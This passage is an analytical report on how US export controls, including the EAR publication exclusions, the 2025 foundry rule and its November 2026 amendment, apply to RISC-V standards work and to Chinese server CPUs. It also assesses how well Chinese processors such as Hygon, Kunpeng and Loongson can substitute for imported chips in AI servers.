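RISC-V extensions easily meet the publication condition, but the technology condition can be harder to meet for server processors. The November 2026 rule amended the part of the EAR that contains both provisions, but BIS's summary describes no change to either.

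### An engineer at a public meeting

Suppose an engineer at an American chip company proposes a new vector instruction for servers. She explains it from California in a public online meeting while a Huawei engineer listens from Shenzhen. The EAR treat a spoken exchange as a release of technology, so in principle she could be exporting to China. If the Huawei engineer were with her in California, it would be a "deemed export", meaning a release to a foreign person inside the United States. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, she could need a licence even for EAR99 technology.

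If an engineer proposes an instruction to a standards group that includes Huawei, the exclusions for published information in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover her proposal if she describes only what the instruction does. An open meeting can count as publication, and her proposal is for a standard that the group intends to publish. Huawei's place on the Entity List then makes no difference, because the list restricts only items that are subject to the EAR.

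The standards provision covers only eligible technology and does not waive national-security controls such as entry 3E002, the American version of the Wassenaar limit of four 64-bit results per cycle. Arm's Neoverse V cores exceed that limit. RISC-V's vector instructions, however, leave the width of the hardware to the designer, so the same instruction can run on a core that produces two results per cycle or on one that produces eight. Explaining the instruction reveals little about how to reach eight, so the explanation probably does not fall under 3E002. The EAR also exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions".

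Suppose the Huawei engineer then asks her how her own company's core keeps an eight-result vector unit supplied with data. An answer could reveal controlled technology, and she could no longer rely on the standards provision, so a company lawyer would tell her not to answer. If she answered at an open meeting, and her employer had agreed to release the information, she might argue that she had published it. That argument would be weaker in a members-only task group, even one that anyone can join for free, and it would fail for a private email to Huawei.

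The rules are also somewhat unclear for slower cores. BIS defines standards-related activity to include "implementing" a standard. A company might claim that this lets it help Huawei build a slower RISC-V core, provided that the technology is EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS created the standards exemption to keep Americans in standards bodies, so a company that used it for a commercial design project would be taking a considerable risk.

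### Barring Americans from joint work

CSET considers a restriction on US persons the only clear option available to BIS, and CSIS calls it the only immediate one, though "not necessarily effective". It would apply to engineers who are US persons, regardless of what they planned to say in task group meetings. They would have to stay away or apply for a licence, which can take months, while task groups often meet every week or two.

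The legal authority is less certain than the House committee suggested. The 2018 Act lists the activities of US persons that the government may control, all of which concern weapons or foreign military, security and intelligence services. The current regulations have a similar list. In October 2022 BIS extended its controls on US persons to support for advanced chipmaking in China, arguing that the chips could contribute to weapons programmes. That argument would be harder to make for a public document that engineers also use to design washing-machine controllers.

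A ban would not affect the ratified specification or contributors who are not US persons. These contributors generally include foreign staff of an American company's subsidiary in Munich or Bangalore, which the EAR treat as a foreign company. Chinese firms would hold a larger share of the votes. In its letter, the committee first asked how the administration planned to prevent Chinese "dominance" of RISC-V, but American withdrawal would make dominance more likely. Redmond similarly argued that the more a country contributes to a standard, the more it can influence its direction. As head of RISC-V International, she had a strong reason to want American members to stay, but the 5G episode supports her argument.

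The engineer could also object that the ban restricted her speech. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes. But the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. A court might accept a ban on coordinating with a few named military suppliers, but it would be less likely to accept a rule that barred Americans from a public meeting of thousands of members because some were Chinese.

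### Sanctions on named parties

Listing more Chinese companies would cut them off from American goods, private core designs and unpublished software, but it would not stop Americans from discussing a RISC-V draft with them, because the standards provision takes that discussion outside the EAR. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS has twice affirmed that US firms may work with Huawei on standards.

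Warner proposed a narrower measure than the House committee's. He asked BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority when US firms contribute to projects in which companies on the Entity List, or on its list of those denied export privileges, hold governance roles. But this authority covers only technology subject to the EAR, and Warner acknowledged that BIS has historically excluded most open-source technology from the EAR. BIS would first have to narrow those exclusions for the projects he described. Even then, Huawei and Phytium could give up their board seats and keep reading the same drafts as ordinary members, or let an unlisted affiliate take their place. BIS's rule extending restrictions to affiliates is on hold until 10 January 2027.

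BIS could instead list RISC-V International. This would frighten American members, and many might resign. It would have little legal effect while the exclusions stand, because public drafts would remain outside the EAR.

The Treasury Department has stronger sanctions, which freeze a target's assets and bar Americans from nearly all dealings with it. They could stop American companies from working with a Chinese member or paying it for services. However, the emergency-powers law behind most of these sanctions exempts information and informational materials, and Treasury has applied that exemption more readily to finished works than to those still in preparation. In 2003 it told the IEEE that editing papers by Iranian authors required a licence, and it reversed its position in 2004. Under these sanctions, companies could probably still exchange the ratified specification freely, but drafting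 jointly with a sanctioned company would be much riskier.

### Changing the exclusion for published technology

BIS could also amend § 734.7 to add an exception for instruction sets or processor cores. It has already made two exceptions, which keep some published encryption software subject to the EAR, along with files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make certain gun parts. With a third, American companies and universities might need a licence to post new material, and the engineer might need one to put her proposal on a public website.

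Chinese companies and universities already hold complete copies of the specification and of many published cores, and a new exception would not remove them. *The RISC-V Reader*, a guide by David Patterson and Andrew Waterman, two of RISC-V's designers, has a free Chinese translation. The United States might claim that a copy in Shanghai was still US-origin technology, but it could not make anyone there delete it. RISC-V International could also keep publishing extensions written by people outside the United States.

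The free-speech objection is strongest here, because the government would be requiring permission before publication. In 1999 a US appeals court held, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, that the EAR's licensing system for encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The EAR still make an odd distinction from that period, covering encryption code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book.

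An instruction set specification is closer to a book than to encryption code or a gun design file. A computer can compile the code and a machine tool can follow the file, but an engineer has to read the specification and design a circuit from it. A court could still uphold a restriction if the government proved a serious enough danger, though it would be hard to prove that the restriction helped when the specification is available abroad.

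kemitchell thinks that Congress cannot abolish what the commentator calls the "'open'-shaped hole in the export controls" without enormous damage to the software industry, and that lawmakers have therefore singled out RISC-V. A narrow exception would indeed provoke fewer companies. It would also target speech because of its subject, which usually makes a law harder to defend under the First Amendment.

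### Controlling unpublished core designs

The law can restrict private core designs more easily than an open instruction set because a company owns the designs and can refuse to transfer them. Entry 3E002 already covers technology for the fastest cores, including RISC-V cores. BIS could lower the entry's performance limits or require licences for any core design intended for servers. Either change would affect SiFive and other American suppliers, but the engineer could still present her instruction in public.

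The rule would not cover any core that a Chinese company designs for itself, such as those of Alibaba's T-Head unit, or any that a university or institute has published. Chinese customers could also buy cores from non-American suppliers such as Andes Technology in Taiwan, unless the design's use of American technology brought it under the EAR or Taiwan adopted a similar control. An American supplier could lawfully avoid the licence requirement by publishing its core, but it would then be giving away the product it sells.

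## What it takes to turn an open instruction set into a server processor

A free instruction set spares a Chinese chip company licence fees, as CSET notes, but someone still has to design and check the circuits, manufacture and package the chip, and supply the software that makes it useful in an AI server. Free versions exist for some of these parts, and US export rules restrict others:

| Part | Free version | Other suppliers | Do US export rules apply? |
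|---|---|---|---|
| Core design | Several | SiFive (US), Andes (Taiwan), T-Head (China) | To unpublished US designs, for the fastest cores or listed buyers |
| Verification | Test suites and simulators | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany), some Chinese firms | To commercial tools, mainly for listed buyers |
| Memory and input-output controllers | Digital part only | Synopsys, Cadence, some Chinese firms | Mainly for listed buyers |
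| Links to accelerators | Some specifications, few circuits | The same firms, and Nvidia for NVLink | Mainly for listed buyers |
| Design software | Yes, but weak on advanced processes | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens, Empyrean (China) | To certain advanced tools, and for listed buyers |
| Manufacture | No | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | Yes, for processes of 16/14 nanometres and below |
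| Packaging | No | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US), JCET (China) | Yes, under the same rule as manufacture |
| Firmware | Yes | The chip's maker adds its own code | Not to published code |
| Operating system | Yes, Linux | Commercial Linux vendors | Not to published code |
| AI software | Much of it | Nvidia, Huawei and other accelerator makers | To some proprietary software |

### From a published core to a complete chip

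Free core designs are easy to find. Berkeley publishes one called BOOM, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes XiangShan, which is faster. Alibaba's T-Head has published some of its older cores but sells its newest. The free designs are text files in a hardware description language, which engineers can download, alter and run in a simulator.

Verification, the work of checking that a design behaves as intended, is harder to get for free. RISC-V International publishes tests that check whether a core executes each instruction correctly. They do not check whether 64 cores sharing memory will always see the same data, and errors of this kind can corrupt users' files. Engineers look for them by running the whole design for weeks on hardware emulators, which are expensive machines sold by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14 per cent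 of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt. A second attempt on an advanced process costs millions of dollars and takes several months.

The memory and input-output controllers each have two parts. The digital part decides the order of reads and writes and can move from one factory to another with little change. The analogue part, called the PHY, drives the electrical signals, and engineers must design a new one for each manufacturing process. Almost no free PHYs exist for advanced processes, partly because foundries keep the details of those processes confidential. A Chinese company usually buys its PHYs from Synopsys, Cadence or a domestic supplier such as Innosilicon. If it moves its CPU from TSMC to SMIC, it can keep the core's source files but needs new PHYs and a new physical layout.

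PCIe also connects the CPU to almost any accelerator, but faster links depend on the accelerator's maker. Nvidia began licensing NVLink to other CPU designers in 2025, and SiFive said in January 2026 that it would adopt NVLink. Huawei published the specification for its own link, UnifiedBus, in September 2025, so a Chinese CPU designer has a domestic option, though the designer still has to build the circuits.

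Turning source files into a layout takes design software. OpenROAD, a free set of tools, can produce working chips on older processes, but companies building large chips on advanced processes nearly always use tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The permanent controls on these tools are narrower than the licence requirement that BIS imposed for a few weeks in 2025. Since 2022 BIS has required licences for software that designs chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type that TSMC introduced with its 2-nanometre process. Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, reported that BIS added entries 3D992 and 3D993 in December 2024 to control certain other design software, mainly for China and other arms-embargoed countries. A company designing a CPU for SMIC's current processes does not need gate-all-around software, but it still depends on updates from firms that Washington has ordered to stop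 selling once before.

### RVA23 and the problem of optional features

RISC-V lets designers choose which extensions to include. This suits makers of small controllers but causes trouble for software distributors, because a program that uses a vector instruction stops with an error on a processor without a vector unit. A software company could avoid this by using only the base instructions, which leaves the extra features of better chips unused, or by compiling a separate version for every combination of features.

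A RISC-V profile specifies which extensions a processor must include, so that software can rely on them. RISC-V International ratified RVA23, its profile for 64-bit processors that run full operating systems, in October 2024. RVA23 requires the vector extension, which earlier profiles left optional, and support for hypervisors, the programs that cloud companies use to divide one server among several customers. A developer can compile a program once for RVA23 and expect it to run on any conforming chip, from any company in any country.

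Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, made RVA23 the minimum for RISC-V machines in October 2025. Almost no conforming hardware was on sale, and most existing RISC-V boards could not run the new Ubuntu release. The SG2042, a 64-core server processor from the Chinese company Sophgo, shows why a common baseline was necessary. Its cores implement a draft of the vector extension that is incompatible with the ratified version, so standard programs cannot use its vector units.

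A server also needs software, which RVA23 does not supply. Linux, the main compilers, PyTorch and vLLM are open source, and Debian, another widely used version of Linux, has officially supported RISC-V since August 2025. Free firmware such as OpenSBI and U-Boot can start the machine, although the chip's maker must add code that sets up its own memory controllers. RISC-V still lags in speed because programmers have spent decades tuning mathematical libraries for x86 and many years tuning them for Arm. It also lags in the range of software available, and an AI agent may call a commercial program that its vendor sells only for x86. China can do much of the tuning and recompiling itself, and the export rules do not restrict published code, so this work depends more on having enough engineers than on getting permission.

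### CUDA on a RISC-V host

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Part of it runs on the host CPU, where it prepares and launches the GPU's work, so Nvidia has to compile that part for the host's instruction set. Outsiders cannot easily do this for RISC-V because Nvidia has not published the source code of the CUDA libraries that programs call, although it has published the source code of the driver component that runs inside the Linux kernel.

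In July 2025 Nvidia vice-president Frans Sijstermans told a RISC-V conference in Shanghai that the company was bringing CUDA to RISC-V hosts. Nvidia gave no release date, and at the end of 2025 it still offered CUDA only for x86 and Arm hosts. It is unclear whether a supported RISC-V version has come out since. SiFive's adoption of NVLink suggests both companies still expect RISC-V hosts to direct Nvidia GPUs.

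The CUDA port to RISC-V would matter less to China than its announcement in Shanghai suggests. It would let a RISC-V CPU direct Nvidia GPUs, but those are the part of the server that Chinese companies have the most trouble buying. A server with Huawei accelerators needs CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, on its host, and Huawei has built CANN for x86 and for its own Arm-based CPUs. Chinese accelerator makers could port their software to RISC-V without foreign permission, but each would have to find it worth the effort when most of their customers already have x86 or Arm hosts.

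### The rule that applies at the foundry

Whichever of these options a designer chooses, the January 2025 foundry rule applies equally to x86, Arm and RISC-V chips, and to chips with no standard instruction set. BIS wrote the rule because designers could lie about what they were ordering. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI accelerator. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

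Foundries had trouble catching such orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a customer's contract could forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that the file might not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer could also order modest-looking dies and have another company combine them into a controlled product. BIS therefore based the rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check for themselves.

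The rule covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption applies only to these two kinds of company, so a distributor that later resells a finished CPU classifies it in the ordinary way.

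The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or statement from the designer giving the chip's TPP and performance density, provided the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. BIS vets approved designers and names them in the regulations. The first list had 33 companies, including Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but not Arm or SiFive.

Authorised status covers other designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain, mostly allied, countries, provided that neither they nor their ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The vetting form includes questions about whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether the customer is paying more than the market price.

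This arrangement was due to become stricter on 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the date to 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), to give companies more time to apply for approval and itself more time to decide. After that date, a designer keeps authorised status only if it has applied to become approved, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

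A confirmed transistor count below a set limit can also overcome the presumption, whoever designed the chip. Either the foundry must package the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, or a packaging company on an approved list must do it. The packager must then confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gave no separate figure for 2028.

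The manufacturer estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die made on an advanced process by the number of transistors that process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all such dies in the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that this can greatly overstate the true number, so a manufacturer with a borderline chip may count the transistors in the design file instead.

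### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule closed the transistor-count option to many designers. 이 (2026) gives the fullest account in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. A foundry or packager can no longer rely on the count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or one of the countries BIS treats as a concern, which include China and Russia. It must instead rely on assurance from an approved or authorised designer. Morrison Foerster likewise report that the narrowed options depend on where the designer is located or its parent is headquartered.

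According to 이, the change targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in South-East Asia and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make an AI chip in pieces that each fall below the limit. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the option, so honest companies in the five added countries lose it too. A designer based in Malaysia can still apply for approval, because BIS excludes only companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Chinese companies cannot get approved or authorised status.

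BIS says the rule is meant to give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The rule goes further than oversight for a Chinese designer, which now has no way to overcome the presumption. It is less certain how firmly BIS enforces the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported in August 2026 that a House member was calling on the government to enforce the Biden-era requirement that chipmakers investigate their customers.

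### A Chinese server CPU at TSMC

Suppose a Shenzhen company that is not on the Entity List has designed two RISC-V server CPUs without matrix units. It wants TSMC to make them on a 5-nanometre process that fits about 140 million transistors into a square millimetre. The larger CPU has 128 cores and 430 square millimetres of silicon, enough for about 60 billion transistors, the number Alibaba announced for its 128-core Yitian 710. The smaller has 64 cores and 200 square millimetres of silicon, enough for about 28 billion transistors.

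If each core does 256 8-bit operations per cycle at 3 gigahertz, the larger chip has a TPP of about 786 and the smaller about 393. Both are far below 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090, so neither would be controlled on performance alone.

TSMC must nevertheless presume that both are, because 5 nanometres is below the limit for the process. It cannot accept the Shenzhen company's datasheet. What remained until November was the count:

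| | Larger CPU, 60 billion transistors | Smaller CPU, 28 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged in Taiwan by TSMC, before 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | No licence needed under 3A090 |
| Packaged in China, before 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Packaged anywhere, since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Splitting the larger CPU into two dies of 30 billion transistors in one package would not have helped the company, because the rule counts both dies together. The company could have sold two separate 28-billion-transistor CPUs for a two-socket server. That option is no longer available, and the transistor limit no longer affects the outcome for a Chinese designer.

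A licence is unlikely because the Bureau of Industry and Security limited its January 2026 concession to exports from the United States. Shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. Chips made at TSMC's plant in Arizona would count as American exports, but a new Chinese design would fail the concession's other conditions because nobody sells it to American customers.

As a result, a Chinese customer can buy a better CPU from a foreign designer than it can have TSMC make to its own design without a licence. Intel may be able to sell China its 64-core Xeon, with a TPP of 3,041, after notifying BIS. Arm can have its 136-core AGI CPU made at TSMC and sell it to ByteDance, because a British company can qualify as an authorised designer. But TSMC needs a licence to deliver a Chinese-designed CPU with an eighth of the Xeon's TPP, because it must treat the chip as a 3A090.a product for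 data centres, which the notification procedure excludes.

That difference makes it important who counts as the designer. Qualcomm, which is reportedly helping ByteDance with its CPU, is an approved designer. Its statement could overcome the presumption if Qualcomm counts as the CPU's designer, but not if ByteDance does. The January 2025 rule added definitions of a foundry and a packaging company but not of a designer, so who designed a joint project is open to argument.

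### A warning sign that misses most CPUs

Before 2025, foundries relied on a weaker test. In October 2023, BIS told them to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. They had to investigate such orders before going ahead.

CSET pointed out that a warning sign based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made little sense for CPUs, which very rarely contain it. Intel has sold a few Xeons with HBM, but ordinary server processors use memory modules that plug into the board. A Chinese company's order for a CPU without HBM would not have triggered the warning, even if the chip had 60 billion transistors and enough matrix units to exceed the thresholds. CSET recommended a separate warning sign for AI-capable CPUs, one that did not depend on HBM.

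The foundry rule did most of this. Its presumption is based on the manufacturing process, and its limit of 30 billion transistors applied with or without HBM. From January 2027, however, products without HBM get a higher limit of 35 billion. The higher limit helps CPU designers, including any who want to hide matrix units in a CPU. Since November it no longer helps Chinese companies directly, but it could still help a front company in a country that BIS has not added to its list.

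### Making the CPU at SMIC

The Shenzhen company's obvious alternative is SMIC. American law cannot easily stop one Chinese company from delivering a chip to another, so BIS restricts sales of chipmaking machines instead. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020 and cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses at 5 nanometres. It makes chips comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre products with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing some layers several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

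The January 2025 rule also tightened these restrictions by adding equipment, software and technology that sharpen or align the patterns deep-ultraviolet machines print. Entry 3B993 covers equipment that raises the machines' output by more than 1 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended some controls on foreign-made equipment to any plant that an exporter knows is making advanced logic or memory chips, even if the plant is not on the Entity List. These controls make it hard for SMIC to get more wafers out of its existing machines.

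Those wafers also have to supply China's AI accelerators, so making CPUs leaves fewer dies for accelerators. A standard wafer holds about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres. If an accelerator needs two such dies and a server CPU needs one, a rough calculation that ignores defects gives 90,000 accelerators from 2,000 wafers. If SMIC also has to make one CPU for every four accelerators, a common ratio inside AI servers, the same wafers are enough for 80,000 accelerators and 20,000 CPUs. At one CPU per accelerator, the ratio in some forecasts for data centres running AI agents, they are enough for 60,000 of each.

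If China could not import server CPUs, it might have to give up between a ninth and a third of its accelerators to make its own CPUs. This is a better argument for restricting CPU exports than any based on a threshold. The foundry rule already pushes China toward this tradeoff, because every Chinese CPU that TSMC turns away has to wait for capacity at SMIC.

The calculation assumes that wafers limit China's output of accelerators. If the shortage is instead of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024, SMIC could make more CPUs without making fewer accelerators, because CPUs use ordinary memory.

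CPUs also do not need the most advanced process. A design with 20 billion transistors takes up roughly 220 square millimetres on a 7-nanometre process and about 670 on a 14-nanometre one. The 14-nanometre version would be expensive for its speed and use more power, but it would still fit on a single die, and SMIC has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019. A company could also put fewer cores on each chip and install more chips, which is acceptable for most of the work that agents create. SMIC's 14-nanometre lines are subject to the equipment controls too, but they do not take capacity from 7-nanometre accelerators unless the two processes share machines. A 28-nanometre CPU would fall outside the foundry rule, and several foundries could make it, though it would be a poor choice for a new AI server.

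### Which gaps are hardest for China to fill

Manufacturing constrains China most, because neither money nor engineers can quickly replace the machines that SMIC is not allowed to buy. Unlike a published core, which every university in China can download in an afternoon, an additional 7-nanometre production line takes years to build and depends on equipment from a few foreign companies. This limits how many CPUs China can make and how efficient they are, more than whether it can make them at all.

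Chinese suppliers offer both physical-interface circuits (PHYs) and advanced design software, but a designer who changes foundry has to replace the PHYs, and the strongest software still comes from companies that must comply with US government orders. A renewed ban on design software would do the most harm to chips still being designed and would have little effect on processors already in production.

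Software is the largest obstacle specific to RISC-V, since a Chinese company that chooses Arm or x86 avoids much of it. Export controls affect software less than the other obstacles, because RVA23 gives programmers everywhere a common target and Chinese companies can improve the free code for it themselves. Packaging is a smaller difficulty because China has large packaging companies of its own, but packaging a chip there has never been a way around the foundry rule.

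## Chinese processors as substitutes for imported ones

Rules on foundries affect which CPUs Chinese companies can make, but buyers still have to choose those CPUs over a Xeon or an EPYC. A ministry, a hospital and a cloud company can make different decisions about the same Chinese processor because they run different software and face different costs if they change it.

### Good enough, at what cost

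A Chinese processor is a substitute for an imported one if it does a particular task well enough at a total cost that the buyer accepts. It need not be as fast. The total includes the servers, the electricity and space they use, and any work on software:

total cost = number of servers × (price + running cost) + software cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company needs 1,000 imported servers, each of which costs 100,000 yuan to buy and 40,000 yuan to run over its life, for a total of 140 million yuan. A Chinese server costs 80,000 yuan to buy and also 40,000 yuan to run, but does only 70 per cent as much work, so the company needs 1,429 of them, for 171 million yuan. If it also has to spend 20 million yuan on adapting its software, the total rises to 191 million yuan, 37 per cent more than for the imported servers. The company may still choose the Chinese servers if the imported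 ones would arrive six months late, or if it expects to lose access to them.

The software cost barely depends on the number of servers. If the work costs 20 million yuan, a cloud company with 100,000 servers pays 200 yuan per server, while a hospital with 20 servers pays 1 million yuan per server. Large companies that write their own programs can therefore afford changes that smaller ones cannot.

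The easiest change is to another x86 processor, because existing programs run without recompiling. The buyer still has to test them, and they may run somewhat slower if the new chip lacks an instruction they use.

Moving to Arm, LoongArch or RISC-V means recompiling every program, replacing those whose vendors don't support the new instruction set, and retuning the ones that must run fast. In *CPU重回AI算力聚光灯下 本土厂商获“替代窗口”*, a June 2026 article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), the consultant Chai Daixuan said the cost of rewriting software is extremely high for traditional companies. Chai gave this as a reason they might not buy Nvidia's Arm-based Vera, but it also applies to Huawei's Arm processors.

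AI servers are easier to move off x86 because their host CPUs run a fairly narrow set of programs, most of them open source. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, found that servers without x86 processors took 44.8 per cent of world server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* attributes a similar share in the previous quarter to AI clusters. These revenue figures overstate the change, since accelerators account for most of the price of an AI server. UBS put Arm's share of server CPU sales at 17.7 per cent in the first quarter, according to 证券时报. Even so, many operators have evidently found the move worthwhile for AI.

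A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. This works for running the tools that AI agents call, but not for launching GPU kernels. Buyers often combine the options. For example, a company that replaces its Xeons with Loongson processors changes instruction set and probably needs more chips as well.

### The candidates

| Processor | Instruction set | Origin of the core | Process | Cores | Links to accelerators |
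|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon C86-5G | x86 | Hygon, in a line that began with AMD's Zen | Undisclosed | 128, announced | PCIe 5.0, Hygon's HSL |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920 | Arm | Huawei | 7 nm, first made at TSMC | 64 | PCIe 4.0 |
| Huawei Kunpeng 950 | Arm | Huawei | Undisclosed | 96 or 192, announced | UnifiedBus |
| Phytium S5000C | Arm | Phytium | Undisclosed | 64 | PCIe |
| Loongson 3C6000 series | LoongArch | Loongson | About 12 nm | 16 to 64 | PCIe 4.0 |
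| Alibaba XuanTie C950 | RISC-V | Alibaba | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |
| XiangShan | RISC-V | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |

The RISC-V rows are incomplete because XuanTie and XiangShan are core designs, which other companies build into chips. Hygon, Huawei and Phytium are all on the Entity List, and they do not disclose their manufacturing processes because naming a factory could draw attention to it. Loongson is also on the list. It is raising 2.3 billion yuan from investors, including 485 million for core CPU technology on a process identified in its plan only as "Xnm", 证券时报 reports.

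Hygon offers the easiest replacement for a Xeon. Its x86 line began in 2016 with technology licensed from AMD (方, 董 and 方, *海光信息（688041）*, 2025). Hygon's annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), lists telecoms, finance, internet companies, education and transport among the industries that use its CPUs.

Hygon's current server processors have up to 64 cores. Mujtaba (2026), in *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*, describes a successor with 128 cores, each able to run four threads at once. Hygon claims that the new core does over 15 per cent more work per clock cycle than its predecessor and that the chip will rival Intel's Xeon 6. The company describes the chip as mass-produced in one promotional image, but Mujtaba describes it as still in development.

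A 15 per cent gain over an older Hygon core does not show that the new one matches a Xeon. The gain is about the same size as the gains of 13 to 19 per cent that AMD claimed for each of the four main generations it released from 2019 to 2024.

Hygon also gives a peak of 10 trillion double-precision (64-bit) operations per second, with each core performing 32 per clock cycle. With 128 cores, this implies a clock speed of about 2.4 gigahertz. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P has vector units of the same width and would reach about 13 trillion at its all-core boost of 3.2 gigahertz, though it slows down under such work. The Hygon chip would therefore have roughly three-quarters of the Xeon's peak, but a host CPU spends little of its time on this kind of arithmetic.

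Hygon's figure of 32 operations per cycle also has implications for controls on core designs. It equals 16 results per cycle if a combined multiply and add counts as one result, twice as many as the V-series cores that Arm would not license to Alibaba. If Hygon's claim is correct, a Chinese company has designed a wider vector unit than the ones Arm withheld. But width is only one part of a fast core, and Hygon had AMD's design to start from.

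In September 2025, Huawei announced the Kunpeng 950 for early 2026, in versions with 96 and 192 cores. Phytium, the other Arm designer, sells mainly to government bodies and state companies. Like Huawei, it designs its own cores, and its S5000C has 64.

**Loongson** is the most independent of these companies, since it designs its own instruction set as well as its cores. When it launched the 3C6000 series in June 2025, it compared the 32-core version with Intel's Xeon Gold 6338, a 32-core processor from 2021. A 2024 test by the technology site Chips and Cheese gives some support to this modest claim. The site found Loongson's 3A6000 desktop chip, which uses the same core design, roughly comparable with AMD's first Zen cores from 2017.

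Alibaba released the XuanTie C950 in March 2026 and claimed over three times the overall performance of the previous model, according to 证券时报. Two days later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented XiangShan as ready for commercial products, along with an operating system called Ruyi. Four companies, including the start-up SpacemiT, have developed chips from XiangShan. XiangShan's developers have used Arm's Neoverse N2, the server core that Arm could still sell to China, as their target for the newer versions.

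Almost all of these comparisons come from the processors' makers, and the tests used are rarely the same. Kunpeng, Phytium and Hygon processors have been on sale for years, so customers know how they perform, but they mostly keep that knowledge private. The most useful public evidence is which processors companies use with their accelerators.

### The hosts in Chinese AI servers

Huawei's AI servers show that a Chinese host CPU can be good enough. A standard model has eight Ascend accelerators and four Kunpeng 920 CPUs. The CloudMatrix 384 system has the same ratio of one CPU for every two accelerators, with 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 Kunpengs. Servers with eight Nvidia GPUs usually have two Xeons, or one CPU for every four accelerators. The comparison is imperfect because the accelerators differ, but Huawei can evidently train and serve large models with a CPU core design from 2019 by using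 more CPUs per accelerator.

Hygon also makes both CPUs and accelerators, which it calls DCUs. In its *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理(ESG)报告* (2026), Hygon says its HSL link lets its CPUs work closely with AI chips from various makers. Accelerators could also connect without HSL, through the 104 PCIe 5.0 lanes on Hygon's announced 128-core chip. A server with two of these chips would have 208 lanes. Eight accelerators need 128, which leaves 80 for network cards and drives if the link between the CPUs uses none. Mujtaba notes that having this many lanes would reduce the need for PCIe switches from the American company Broadcom.

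Servers with Nvidia's H20 mostly use Intel Xeons, often from the fourth or fifth generation. Chinese accelerators such as Cambricon's attach over PCIe, and their makers generally support Intel or Hygon host CPUs and often Arm ones. A server with a Chinese accelerator may therefore still have an American CPU.

Nvidia, AMD and Chinese companies shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, and Chinese companies held nearly 41 per cent of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). If this share is by number of cards, foreign makers supplied about 2.4 million. At two to four accelerators per CPU, those cards needed roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million host processors, most of them probably from Intel or AMD. Chinese companies have replaced many imported accelerators but a smaller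 share of imported host processors.

A slower host processor makes tasks take longer, even where it works as a substitute. If a Chinese core ran at 70 per cent of the speed of an imported one, an agent that spent 25 to 65 per cent of its time on CPU work would take about 11 to 28 per cent longer to finish a software-writing task.

### How much of this depends on RISC-V?

Chinese substitutes for imported processors have so far relied very little on RISC-V. The Chinese processors that already direct accelerators in large numbers use Arm or x86, and Loongson has its own instruction set. Even if Congress had been able to deny China RISC-V in 2023, Kunpeng and Hygon hosts would still exist.

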